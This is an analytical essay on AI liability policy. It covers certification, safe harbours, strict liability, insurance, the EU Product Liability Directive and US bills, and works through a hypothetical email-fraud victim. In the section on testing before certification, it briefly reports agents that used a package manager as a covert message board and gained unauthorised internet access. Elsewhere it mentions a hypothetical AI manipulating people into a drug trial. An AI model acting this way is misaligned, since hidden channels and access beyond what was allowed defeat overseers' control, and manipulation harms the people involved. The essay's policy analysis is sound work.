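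Making immunity conditional on developers following their own protocols may even make those protocols worse. Suppose Modelco has a 1% chance of missing any given commitment. If it made five commitments, it would keep them all 95% of the time, but if it made 50, it would do so only about 60% of the time. If one lapse could end its immunity, its lawyers would advise it to make only five. An outside auditor could object to a protocol with so few commitments, but SB 3444 does not require an outside audit.

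Publication alone should therefore never earn immunity. Legislatures could still encourage firms to be candid by stopping plaintiffs from using a developer's public report of a fault as proof that the developer was careless. American courts already treat repairs made after an accident in much the same way, so that firms are not afraid to make them. Hale could still use Modelco's internal records to show what the company knew before the fraud, and Modelco would have less reason to keep the fault secret.

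## Heavier liability for uncertified systems

A government can also encourage firms to seek certification by increasing liability for uncertified firms while leaving certified firms' liability roughly as it is today. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposes such a scheme, in which a federal agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones.

### A two-track scheme

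A developer seeking a certificate would give the agency its complete source code, its test results and anything else relevant to safety, and the agency would then run its own tests. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies that developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable, jointly and severally, for the harm it caused.

Strict liability removes the hardest parts of Ruth Hale's case, which are showing that Modelco owed her a duty and what a careful developer would have done. She would only have to show that the model caused her loss. Suppose this raised her chance of winning from 30% to 90%, with the remaining doubt due to the fraudster's part in the loss. Ten thousand claims like hers would then cost Modelco $360 million on average without a certificate and $120 million with one.

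Under Scherer's proposal, if every company behind a certified system was insolvent, a victim who had won in court could claim the shortfall from a public fund. Agency fees or Congress would finance the fund. It would not pay victims of uncertified systems, which has some logic because the agency vouched only for the systems it certified. But those victims seem more likely to face a company that cannot pay.

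Testing before certification would be exempt from strict liability, because developers would otherwise face their greatest legal risk while gathering the evidence that the agency needs. To qualify, they would have to test in a closed environment, which might mean keeping the system off networked computers. The activity behind the Hugging Face breach would probably not have met that condition. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a researcher's account in which OpenAI's agents used a software package manager as a message board during a training run, then gained unauthorised access to the internet. It is less clear whether strict liability would have applied, because the main model behind the breach was not on sale. Scherer applies strict liability in one passage to systems offered commercially and in another to any company that develops AI without a certificate.

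Each certificate would cover a particular version of a system, and the agency could limit it to certain settings. If the parties disagreed about its scope, a judge would hold a hearing before trial to find the point at which the system departed from the certified version. Defendants responsible for the system before that point would be liable only for negligence, and those responsible after it would be strictly liable. If the agency had certified Modelco's model without email access, Parcelco would probably be strictly liable to Hale while Modelco kept its protection. Developers that update their models every week would have trouble staying within their certificates. Scherer suggests a shortened review for new versions, like the one for generic drugs.

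### Why not a power to ban

Scherer thought that an agency able to ban products would stifle innovation, and that liability could make firms careful without a ban. A company that sells an uncertified system has to charge enough to pay for the harm the system causes, so a dangerous system becomes expensive to sell.

The main advantage over licensing is that a safe system can still reach the public if the agency wrongly refuses to certify it. The developer can sell it anyway and will seldom have to pay damages, because a safe system seldom hurts anyone. But the developer can also sell a dangerous system that the agency correctly refused, and the law responds only after the harm. Scherer concedes that something as strict as drug approval might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk. This concession is significant today because catastrophic risk is the main subject of the federal bills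 on advanced models.

Scherer also wanted specialists at the agency to judge whether a system was safe, and courts to decide what happened in a particular case and who was responsible. His reason was that a jury sees only the case in which something went wrong, and hears from experts picked by the two sides.

### Smaller steps than strict liability

A legislature could instead presume that an uncertified system was defective, or that its developer had been careless, and let the developer prove otherwise. It could go further and reverse the burden of proof on causation, so that Modelco would have to show Hale would have lost her money anyway. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, has proposed a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. Its consultation opened on October 8, 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan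 Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). That presumption does not depend on certification, but a certification law could use the same device.

Another option is punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish and deter. Juries can usually award them only for very bad conduct, but a statute could let juries treat the decision to sell a high-risk system without a certificate as such conduct.

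Contracts can undo much of the effect of heavier liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Hale signed nothing, so such a term could not stop her from suing Modelco. But if Parcelco had also agreed to reimburse Modelco, Parcelco would bear the cost, and Modelco would have less reason to seek a certificate.

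Some legislatures void such terms. New York did so for liability waivers in a law on companion chatbots for minors, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). A ban on waivers works better if it covers both certified and uncertified developers. If it covered only uncertified ones, Parcelco could recover its losses from an uncertified supplier but not from a certified one, which would give it a reason to choose the uncertified supplier.

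Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that a victim who wins in court will collect damages. Scherer mentions it as a more market-based alternative to certification. A legislature could combine the two by requiring insurance only of firms whose systems are uncertified. Those firms would then have to find an insurer willing to cover a system that no certifier had examined.

### The European Union's revised directive

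European law already makes it easier to sue a company that has broken safety rules. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Suppose an AI-controlled robot in Parcelco's European warehouse runs into Jan Novak, a visitor, and breaks his leg. Safety law requires the robot to stop when someone steps into its path, but this one did not. Under Article 4, software is a product, and under Article 8, the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Novak can therefore sue both the robot's manufacturer and the company that supplied its software.

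Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. Novak's broken leg qualifies, but Hale's $40,000 loss would not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Novak has to prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them. Article 9 helps him by letting a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible, and Article 10 sets out several presumptions in his favour.

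| What Novak establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of the damage he suffered | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
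| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The robot did not comply with a rule meant to prevent collisions, so the court presumes that it was defective. The court also presumes that the defect caused Novak's injury, because a collision is the typical result of that defect. The defendants can rebut either presumption. They could rebut the second, for example, by showing that Novak would have broken his leg even if the robot had stopped.

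The presumption applies only if the broken rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the manufacturer had broken only a record-keeping rule, Novak would probably get no presumption from it. A missing certificate is harder to classify. Where the law requires an outside check before sale, Novak could argue that the check exists to prevent injuries like his. The manufacturer would answer that the check is a procedure and that only the robot's features can make it unsafe. Courts will have to decide which view is right.

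Certification does not make a firm immune from liability under the directive. Article 11 gives manufacturers a defence if compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect, or if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. They usually cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under their control or their failure to supply a necessary safety update. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and Article 15 prevents companies from excluding their liability by contract.

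Member states have to write these rules into national law by December 9, 2026. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But Novak could not rely on the directive against a private company, and might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay. National laws will still differ somewhat even where countries meet the deadline, because Article 18 lets them remove the defence based on scientific knowledge for certain products.

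The presumption for broken safety rules will have a limited effect on AI at first because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, although many product safety rules do. The first official standard under the Act, which covers quality management, appeared on October 14, 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. That standard is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it does not break a mandatory rule or trigger the presumption. An American state that wanted to penalise firms for lacking a voluntary certificate would therefore have to do more than copy Article 10.

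### Liability with or without a certificate

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of frontier AI should pay for the harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and to keeping wild animals.

The argument rests on how few of a defendant's choices courts examine in negligence cases. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. A court would likewise ask whether Modelco ran the usual tests, but would seldom ask whether it should have released the model at all. In Weil's example, which is close to Hale's case, a developer takes all the standard precautions and somebody breaks the safeguards to run a huge internet scam. The developer will probably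 owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Scherer's scheme would leave certified firms under that same negligence rule, but an agency would already have assessed whether the model was safe enough to certify. Weil doubts that any regulator can write rules that ensure the safety of frontier AI, so he wants developers to assess safety themselves, with their own money at stake. Scherer's approach gives firms a clear way to limit their risk if the agency's tests are good, but a certified developer has little financial reason to guard against dangers that the tests missed.

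Weil replies that strict liability slows innovation only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. This is too simple, because a developer cannot charge for all of a model's benefits. If a model does $100 million of good and $30 million of harm, but customers pay only $20 million more than it costs to run, strict liability makes releasing it unprofitable even though the public would gain. Weil's argument works better for severe risks, where the harm is more likely to exceed both the developer's profit and the total benefits.

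Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system might do something much worse.

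Whether courts can cover the risk of catastrophe by awarding damages for near misses depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can cover the whole risk by awarding $10 billion for each one. If there are only ten, courts would have to award $1 trillion for each, far more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Weil accepts that approval before release may be needed as a backstop if near misses are rare.

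The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards far above nine times the victim's compensation would be valid, and nine times Hale's loss is $360,000. Judges may also consider harm that could have happened, which helps Weil's case, but counting a catastrophe that never occurred would extend that principle a long way.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, drafted two model state bills in 2026. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its models killed at least 100 people, caused substantial injury or illness to at least 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over 12 months, whereas the FRONTIER Act applies to single incidents.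 Just over 25,000 frauds like Hale's would pass the $1 billion threshold if a court accepted that stolen money counts as property damage.

This bill would make only frontier developers liable, jointly and severally with any others that helped to develop the model. Parcelco would be exempt, though Hale could still sue it under other law. The bill would also void contract terms that require customers to reimburse a developer for this liability.

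The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers less extreme harms. It would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else caused the harm by altering the model in an unforeseeable way, but routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration. Developers would have to keep records of tests, overrides and incidents for at least six years, and a court could assume that any relevant records they could not produce were unfavourable to them.

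This second bill would also cover Knockwell, which turned a fairly small model into a hacking tool. It applies to firms that control a sufficiently dangerous general-purpose model, even if they have never done a training run above 10^26 operations. The catastrophic-harm bill applies only to firms that have done such a run.

Neither bill reduces liability for certified firms. Under the product liability bill, compliance with regulations or voluntary standards does not by itself defeat a claim. But courts would have to consider whether a developer's testing was rigorous and independent, so an outside audit could help the developer show that its model was not defective.

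### Proposals in Congress

Liability became a prominent issue in Congress after the Hugging Face breach. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026, argued that AI developers should answer for faulty products like any other manufacturer. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

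The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

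MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley's slogan for the plan was "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill is narrower than the slogan suggests, because it requires recklessness or a failure to take reasonable precautions rather than imposing strict liability. A certificate could therefore be important evidence that a developer's safeguards were reasonable. Hale would probably gain nothing, because she lost her money to a deceptive email, not to hacking.

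Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could help people in Hale's position. But Crowell & Moring describes the draft as creating claims over hacking incidents, and if it does only that, it would not cover her either. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

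Two earlier proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Victims could sue over negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 expressly includes financial harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*), so it would suit Hale best.

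Congress has passed none of these proposals, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI. If Congress raised liability for every developer, a safe harbour would become more valuable, because a certificate would protect firms from larger claims.

### What could go wrong

A large enough penalty would make certification compulsory in practice. If Sprig's model had been used in the 10,000 frauds, strict liability would cost the company $360 million on average, or 18 times its annual revenue. Investors and customers would probably insist on a certificate long before anyone sued. Scherer wanted some of this pressure, since joint and several liability gives distributors and operators a reason to examine an uncertified system carefully.

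For firms whose systems do little harm, heavier liability is still milder than a licensing requirement. The maker of a tool that sorts holiday photographs could skip certification and hardly notice strict liability, whereas a broad licensing law would keep the tool off the market until a regulator approved it. The difference shrinks when joint and several liability makes a firm pay the share of damages owed by a criminal who can't be found. It also shrinks if certifiers are scarce, because a careful developer could face the higher liability just because it is waiting to be certified. Heavier liability should therefore start only once there are enough certifiers to meet demand.

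Open-weight developers would find it harder to keep a certificate. Scherer suggests that a developer could lose its protection if it let distributors modify a certified system, yet modification is one of the main reasons to publish weights. Speakers at the panel Keith covered pointed out that responsibility also becomes harder to trace after several parties have changed a model.

Lawmakers can limit the burden. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, although a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill makes open-weight developers liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. Those limits would protect most academics and hobbyists, but a large company that publishes a very capable model would still bear a significant burden, and probably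 should, because it cannot recall the model. A certificate for open weights would have to cover how the model behaves after someone has removed its safeguards.

A more serious problem is that heavier liability has the most effect on firms with money to lose. Suppose Modelco and a small rival each expect to cause $360 million of harm, but the rival has only $2 million in assets. Modelco has to plan for the full amount, while the rival can lose no more than $2 million, so raising liability further would not change the rival's behaviour. Scherer warns that strict liability can lead some companies to leave an industry. If Modelco left, some of its customers might move to the rival.

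The simplest remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that may have to pay has reason to charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it. Another remedy is to make the firm's customers liable. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A customer such as Parcelco would then be more careful about buying from a supplier with no assets. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill exempts deployers, which removes that incentive, but it makes parent companies liable if they manage a subsidiary's AI development. None of these remedies works well against a foreign developer that offers free downloads and has no assets in the country.

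Finally, the missing certificate may have had nothing to do with the harm. Suppose Modelco took every precaution that a certifier would have required but had not finished the paperwork when Hale received the email. A New York court faced a similar question in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where a patient claimed that an unlicensed chiropractor's treatment had left her paralysed. The court held that the lack of a licence did not prove careless treatment. New York's legislature later changed this rule, and practising medicine without authorisation now counts as initial evidence of negligence.

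Supporters of strict liability can reply that Modelco would be paying for harm its model caused, whether or not the model was certified. That justifies strict liability in general, but it doesn't explain why an equally careful firm with a certificate should pay less for the same harm. A rebuttable presumption would work better. Modelco would lose if it could not explain what precautions it had taken, but it could defeat the presumption by proving that its system would have passed certification. The presumption should also apply only when the missing certificate is relevant to the harm, as Article 10 requires for safety rules, so that a developer without a biological weapons certificate does not face a presumption in a case about email fraud.

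## When a firm would choose to be certified

A firm that is free to choose will get certified if the certificate is worth more to it than it costs. The main benefit is a fall in expected liability, which is what the firm would pay victims in an average year. A certificate may also attract customers or open up a market. Against this, the firm has to pay for the certification and for any extra precautions the standard requires. With everything measured per year, the firm should certify if

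(p₀q₀ − p₁q₁) × min(H, W) + G > K + C

where:

- p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a serious accident without and with the certificate;
- q₀ and q₁ are the chances that the firm has to pay if the accident happens, again without and with the certificate;
- H is the harm the accident would do, in dollars;
- W is the most the firm could pay, so min(H, W) is whichever of the two is smaller;
- G is the extra profit from sales or market access that the certificate brings;
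- K is the cost of getting and keeping the certificate;
- C is the cost of the added care.

The liability part of this rule comes from Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which assumes that firms are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. A firm that fears ruin would pay somewhat more for protection than the rule implies.

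### A billion-dollar accident

The figures in this example are all invented. Each year there is a 1% chance that Modelco's model contributes to an accident that does $1 billion of harm. Certification costs $5 million a year. To begin with, it brings no extra sales, requires no extra care and does not change the risk.

If the accident happens, Modelco has a 30% chance of having to pay under negligence, 90% under strict liability and 10% if it is certified and has a safe harbour. Its expected liability is therefore $3 million a year under negligence (1% × 30% × $1 billion), $9 million under strict liability and $1 million with the safe harbour. The last column of the table covers Sprig, a start-up that poses the same risk but could pay at most $50 million.

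| Scheme | Modelco's liability without a certificate | With a certificate | Modelco saves | Sprig saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour alone | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Heavier liability alone | $9 million | $3 million | $6 million | $0.3 million |
| Both | $9 million | $1 million | $8 million | $0.4 million |

With the safe harbour alone, Modelco would spend $5 million to save $2 million, so it would do better under the status quo, with which Ball says the voluntary scheme competes. Ball's version of the safe harbour would save Modelco even less because it covers only misuse by other people. The saving would be $1 million if such misuse accounted for half of the risk.

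A safe harbour combined with heavier liability for uncertified firms would give the firm enough reason to be certified, with $3 million to spare. Heavier liability alone would also be enough, but only just. If the standard required $2 million a year of extra precautions, the total cost would rise to $7 million and only the combination would be enough.

### Firms that cannot pay

Even together, the two levers save Sprig only $0.4 million a year. With these odds, a $5 million certificate pays for itself only if a firm could pay more than $625 million in damages.

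A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a party with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000. Such parties take too little care and take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. An AI firm with few assets might release a model that a richer firm would hold back.

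Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a firm that spends $x million a year on safety has a yearly accident risk of 0.1/x, so spending $10 million gives a risk of 1% and spending $5 million gives a risk of 2%. If an accident would cause $1 billion in harm, the ideal amount is $10 million, because it minimizes the total of safety spending and expected harm. A firm that could pay only $300 million, and is certain to be sued if an accident happens, would spend about $5.5 million under strict liability because it can't lose more than $300 million. Under negligence, with a clear legal standard of $10 million, the same firm would spend $10 million, since meeting the standard frees it from liability and costs less than the $11 million it would otherwise expect to spend on safety and damages.

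A firm with only $50 million would spend about $2.2 million under either rule, which leaves a risk of 4.5%. The advantage of negligence also depends on care not using up the money available for damages. If it does, strict liability produces more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*.

Compulsory insurance could give Sprig the same reason as Modelco to get certified. If Sprig had to carry $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $9 million a year without a certificate and $1 million with one. But Sprig's revenue is $20 million, so even the cheaper option, at $6 million including the certificate, might put it out of business. That would be a good result only if its model does more harm than good.

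Insurance also works only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. In Shavell's model, a firm that must insure fully with an insurer who cannot observe its care takes no care at all, because an accident no longer costs it anything. A certifier's report could give the insurer some of the information it needs. The alternative is to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may shut out some firms that ought to operate. A company with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm causes expected harm of only $100,000 a year. It may be well able to pay that without having $1 billion.

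### Care after certification

Suppose Modelco discovers a precaution that would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, preventing $1 million of expected harm. If Modelco is uncertified and strictly liable, the precaution saves it $0.9 million. With certification and the safe harbour, it saves $0.1 million. If the precaution costs $0.5 million, an uncertified Modelco will adopt it, but a certified Modelco will skip it unless the certifier requires it. The certifier may not know enough to require it, because a developer is often the first to learn of a new danger in its own model.

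A stronger safe harbour gives firms more reason to get certified but less reason to do more than the standard requires. Raising liability for uncertified firms avoids this trade-off because it leaves certified firms' liability unchanged. Under ordinary negligence, with a 30% chance of paying, the precaution would reduce a certified Modelco's expected liability by $0.3 million. The saving would probably be larger, because extra care also makes a court less likely to find the firm careless. If the chance of paying fell from 30% to 25%, expected liability would drop from $3 million to $2.25 million, and the precaution would be worth its price.

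In this example, a legislature that makes uncertified firms strictly liable would do better not to add a safe harbour if the added care costs less than $1 million a year. If it costs more, a damages cap or a weak presumption could make up the difference while leaving certified firms with some liability.

### A fine of $1 million a day

Unlike liability, fines do not depend on an accident. Suppose certification were compulsory and a firm operating without it were fined $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for most breaches. A year without a certificate would cost Modelco $365 million. Both liability levers together are worth eight days of fines to Modelco and less than ten hours of fines to Sprig.

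A regulator would not need to catch every firm that skipped certification. If a firm that was caught faced a full year of fines, a 1.4% chance of getting caught would be enough to make Modelco pay $5 million for a certificate. Sprig could lose only $50 million, so its chance of getting caught would have to be 10%. A regulator could still achieve that, since it can easily check whether a firm holds a certificate.

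The fine is much better at getting poorly funded firms certified. But it is the same size whether a model is dangerous or harmless, and it gives a certified firm no reason to exceed the standard.

### Changing the assumptions

The example so far assumes that certification does not make Modelco any safer. If the standard halves the risk to 0.5%, Modelco's expected liability with the safe harbour falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. The safe harbour alone then saves it $2.5 million, half the cost of the certificate. Even a very effective standard barely changes the firm's decision, because most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people.

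The certificate prevents $5 million of expected harm a year and costs $5 million, so society as a whole breaks even. With both levers, Modelco is $3.5 million better off than it would be uncertified under strict liability, and that gain comes from victims. Without the certificate, victims would suffer $10 million of harm in an average year and recover $9 million. With it, they would suffer $5 million and recover $0.5 million. Their uncompensated losses would rise from $1 million to $4.5 million, even though there would be half as many accidents.

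Victims do better under the scheme than under ordinary negligence, where they would bear $7 million a year. A legislature could therefore present the scheme as a gain or a loss for victims, depending on which law it used for comparison.

The case for certification is stronger when the potential harm is larger. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, halving the risk prevents $50 million of expected harm a year for the same $5 million. But a firm that could pay at most $1 billion would save no more on liability than before, so its incentive to get certified would not grow with the harm.

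Firms also act on the risk they believe they pose. With both levers, certification saves a firm money only if its yearly risk is above 0.625%. A developer that puts its risk at 0.5% will stay uncertified, expecting to save $4 million, even if the true figure is 1%. The overconfident firms that may most need an outside check are therefore the least likely to volunteer for one.

If certification brought Modelco more than $3 million a year in extra profit, perhaps from one large customer that insisted on a certificate, the safe harbour alone would be enough to make certification worthwhile. The safe harbour also works better for common misuse than for rare disasters. In the earlier example, an affirmative defence cut the average cost of 10,000 frauds like Ruth Hale's from $120 million to $12 million. If Modelco expected a wave of fraud on that scale once in 20 years, the defence would save it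 an average of $5.4 million a year, slightly more than the certificate costs.

### Liability or regulation

Governments must also decide whether certification should be voluntary. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

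Liability usually has the advantage on information, because a firm knows its own product better than a regulator does. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator knows the average harm that firms could do but cannot tell the firms apart, so it sets one standard for all. If one developer's AI model could do $200 million of harm and another's could do $1.8 billion, then with the same link between spending and risk as before, they should spend about $4.5 million and $13.4 million respectively. The regulator knows only that the average is $1 billion, so it makes both spend $10 million. The first developer then spends more than twice what it should, and the second spends too little.

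A regulator may know more than firms do about dangers they all share, for instance because every developer has to report its incidents to the same office. Shavell extends the model to cover this, and finds that regulation can then correct firms that underestimate the risk. This seems realistic for frontier AI, where each developer knows its own model but may not hear about a rival's near miss.

Regulation has an advantage over liability for catastrophes because the firm may be unable to pay for the harm, as in Sprig's case. It also has an advantage for harms that are hard to trace or thinly spread, because the firm may never be sued. If a faulty agent overcharges a million people by $20 each, it does $20 million of harm, but hardly any of them would think it worth hiring a lawyer. Hale has more reason to sue, but she might never learn which company's model wrote the email.

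Liability tends to cost less to run than certification, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while a certifier has to examine every firm every year. If 50 developers each posed a 1% yearly risk of an accident and paid $5 million a year for certification, they would spend $250 million a year to guard against an accident expected about once every two years. Halving the risk would justify that spending if each accident did $10 billion of harm, but not if each did $100 million.

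These factors favour compulsory certification for catastrophic risks and a larger role for liability in ordinary fraud. The two can be combined. In Shavell's model, liability alone is best if firms can pay for all the harm they cause and victims always sue. If firms rarely have to pay for that harm, liability adds nothing to regulation. Between these extremes, using both is best.

Suppose the two developers are both strictly liable, with a 90% chance of having to pay and enough money to do so. The more dangerous firm would voluntarily spend about $12.7 million. The regulator could then lower the compulsory minimum from $10 million to the $4.5 million that suits the safer firm, without making the dangerous one any less careful. But if a generous safe harbour cut the chance of paying to 10% for firms that met the standard, the dangerous firm would spend only the minimum, and the regulator would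 have to raise it back to $10 million.

### Setting a standard alongside negligence

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, firms can always pay and victims always sue. The problem is that firms don't know how much care a court will demand.

Under negligence, extra care makes accidents less likely and makes a court less likely to find the firm careless if one happens. The second effect depends on how clear the legal standard is. Suppose a $1 million precaution would reduce expected harm from $10 million to $9 million, so that it is just worth its cost to society. If the standard is fairly clear, the precaution might cut the chance of a finding of negligence from 50% to 10%. Expected liability would fall from $5 million to $0.9 million, so the firm would pay for this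 precaution and for others that are not worth their cost to society. If the standard is vague, the chance might fall only from 50% to 47%. Expected liability would fall by about $0.8 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the firm would refuse.

Kolstad and colleagues find that firms take too much care when they are slightly uncertain about the legal standard, and too little when they are very uncertain. They give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. The standard for AI is similarly uncertain, because no jury has yet decided how much testing a careful developer would do.

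A compulsory minimum helps when firms take too little care. In the model, firms know that no court will accept less than the minimum, so they expect courts to demand more care, and they take more. When firms are already too careful, a minimum makes things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, call the argument a conjecture and complete it.

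The best minimum standard is generally below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit leads firms to make up the difference. The regulator should set the standard at the ideal level only if firms face no liability. The model assumes that a firm can meet the official standard and still lose in court. If a safe harbour removes that risk, the argument for a lower standard no longer holds.

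Stronger protection should therefore require a stricter standard. California's standards can be fairly loose because an audit there is only evidence for the court to weigh. Illinois's SB 3444 went against this principle by combining near-immunity with some of the weakest conditions of any proposal. The model assumes that the government enforces the minimum standard perfectly. If certifiers sometimes pass firms that fall short of it, there is even more reason to keep certified firms partly liable.

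### How a weak standard can backfire

A standard can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong firm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, much as Parcelco adapts Modelco's model. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the system, and the specialist can make it safer. Safer systems earn more revenue, but the cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount done, so doubling the work quadruples the cost.

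In the paper's simplest example, the system reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes half of that. The regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 0.49, which the system already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops its own safety work. The specialist does all the safety work, keeps almost no profit and stops at 0.49.

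The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but the same equations allow larger ones. If the firms split the revenue equally, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop work and leaves the final system at the required level, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement makes the final system less safe however the firms share the revenue, unless one of them takes it all. In a version with three specialists and a choice between safety and performance, regulating only the specialists made two of the three final products less safe.

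Requirements on both firms can work much better. In the same simple example, suppose the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1. Final safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm's profit rises by a third. Both firms would have liked to do more safety work from the start, because each gains revenue from the other's efforts, but without regulation to bind them, neither could trust the other to keep its side of a deal.

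This result depends on buyers paying more for safer systems. That is plausible for an agent that might embarrass Parcelco in front of its customers, but less so for an AI model that might help a stranger build a weapon. The theoretical model behind the result also has only one developer, and firms in it always obey the rules or leave the market.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find the backfiring effect in a model with several competing specialists. There, a requirement that the specialists already exceed changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces the developer's safety work. One likely reason is that fees in Tsoy's model are negotiated after the developer has done its safety work, so a safer AI model can command a higher fee. Very strict requirements do cut profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and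 leaves out catastrophic risks.

The effect appears in only one of the two models, so it is a possibility to guard against rather than a reason to avoid regulating deployers. The danger is greatest when a deployer's contract fixes the price before the developer has finished its safety work. A legislature that wanted to certify companies like Parcelco could avoid most of this danger by also requiring a minimum level of safety from Modelco.

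## How liability is shared among developers, deployers and insurers

An AI agent often involves three companies. Suppose Modelco trained the model, a software firm called Portway turned it into a customer-service agent for delivery companies, and Parcelco used the agent that emailed Ruth Hale. A law that requires or rewards certification must specify which of them should hold the certificate.

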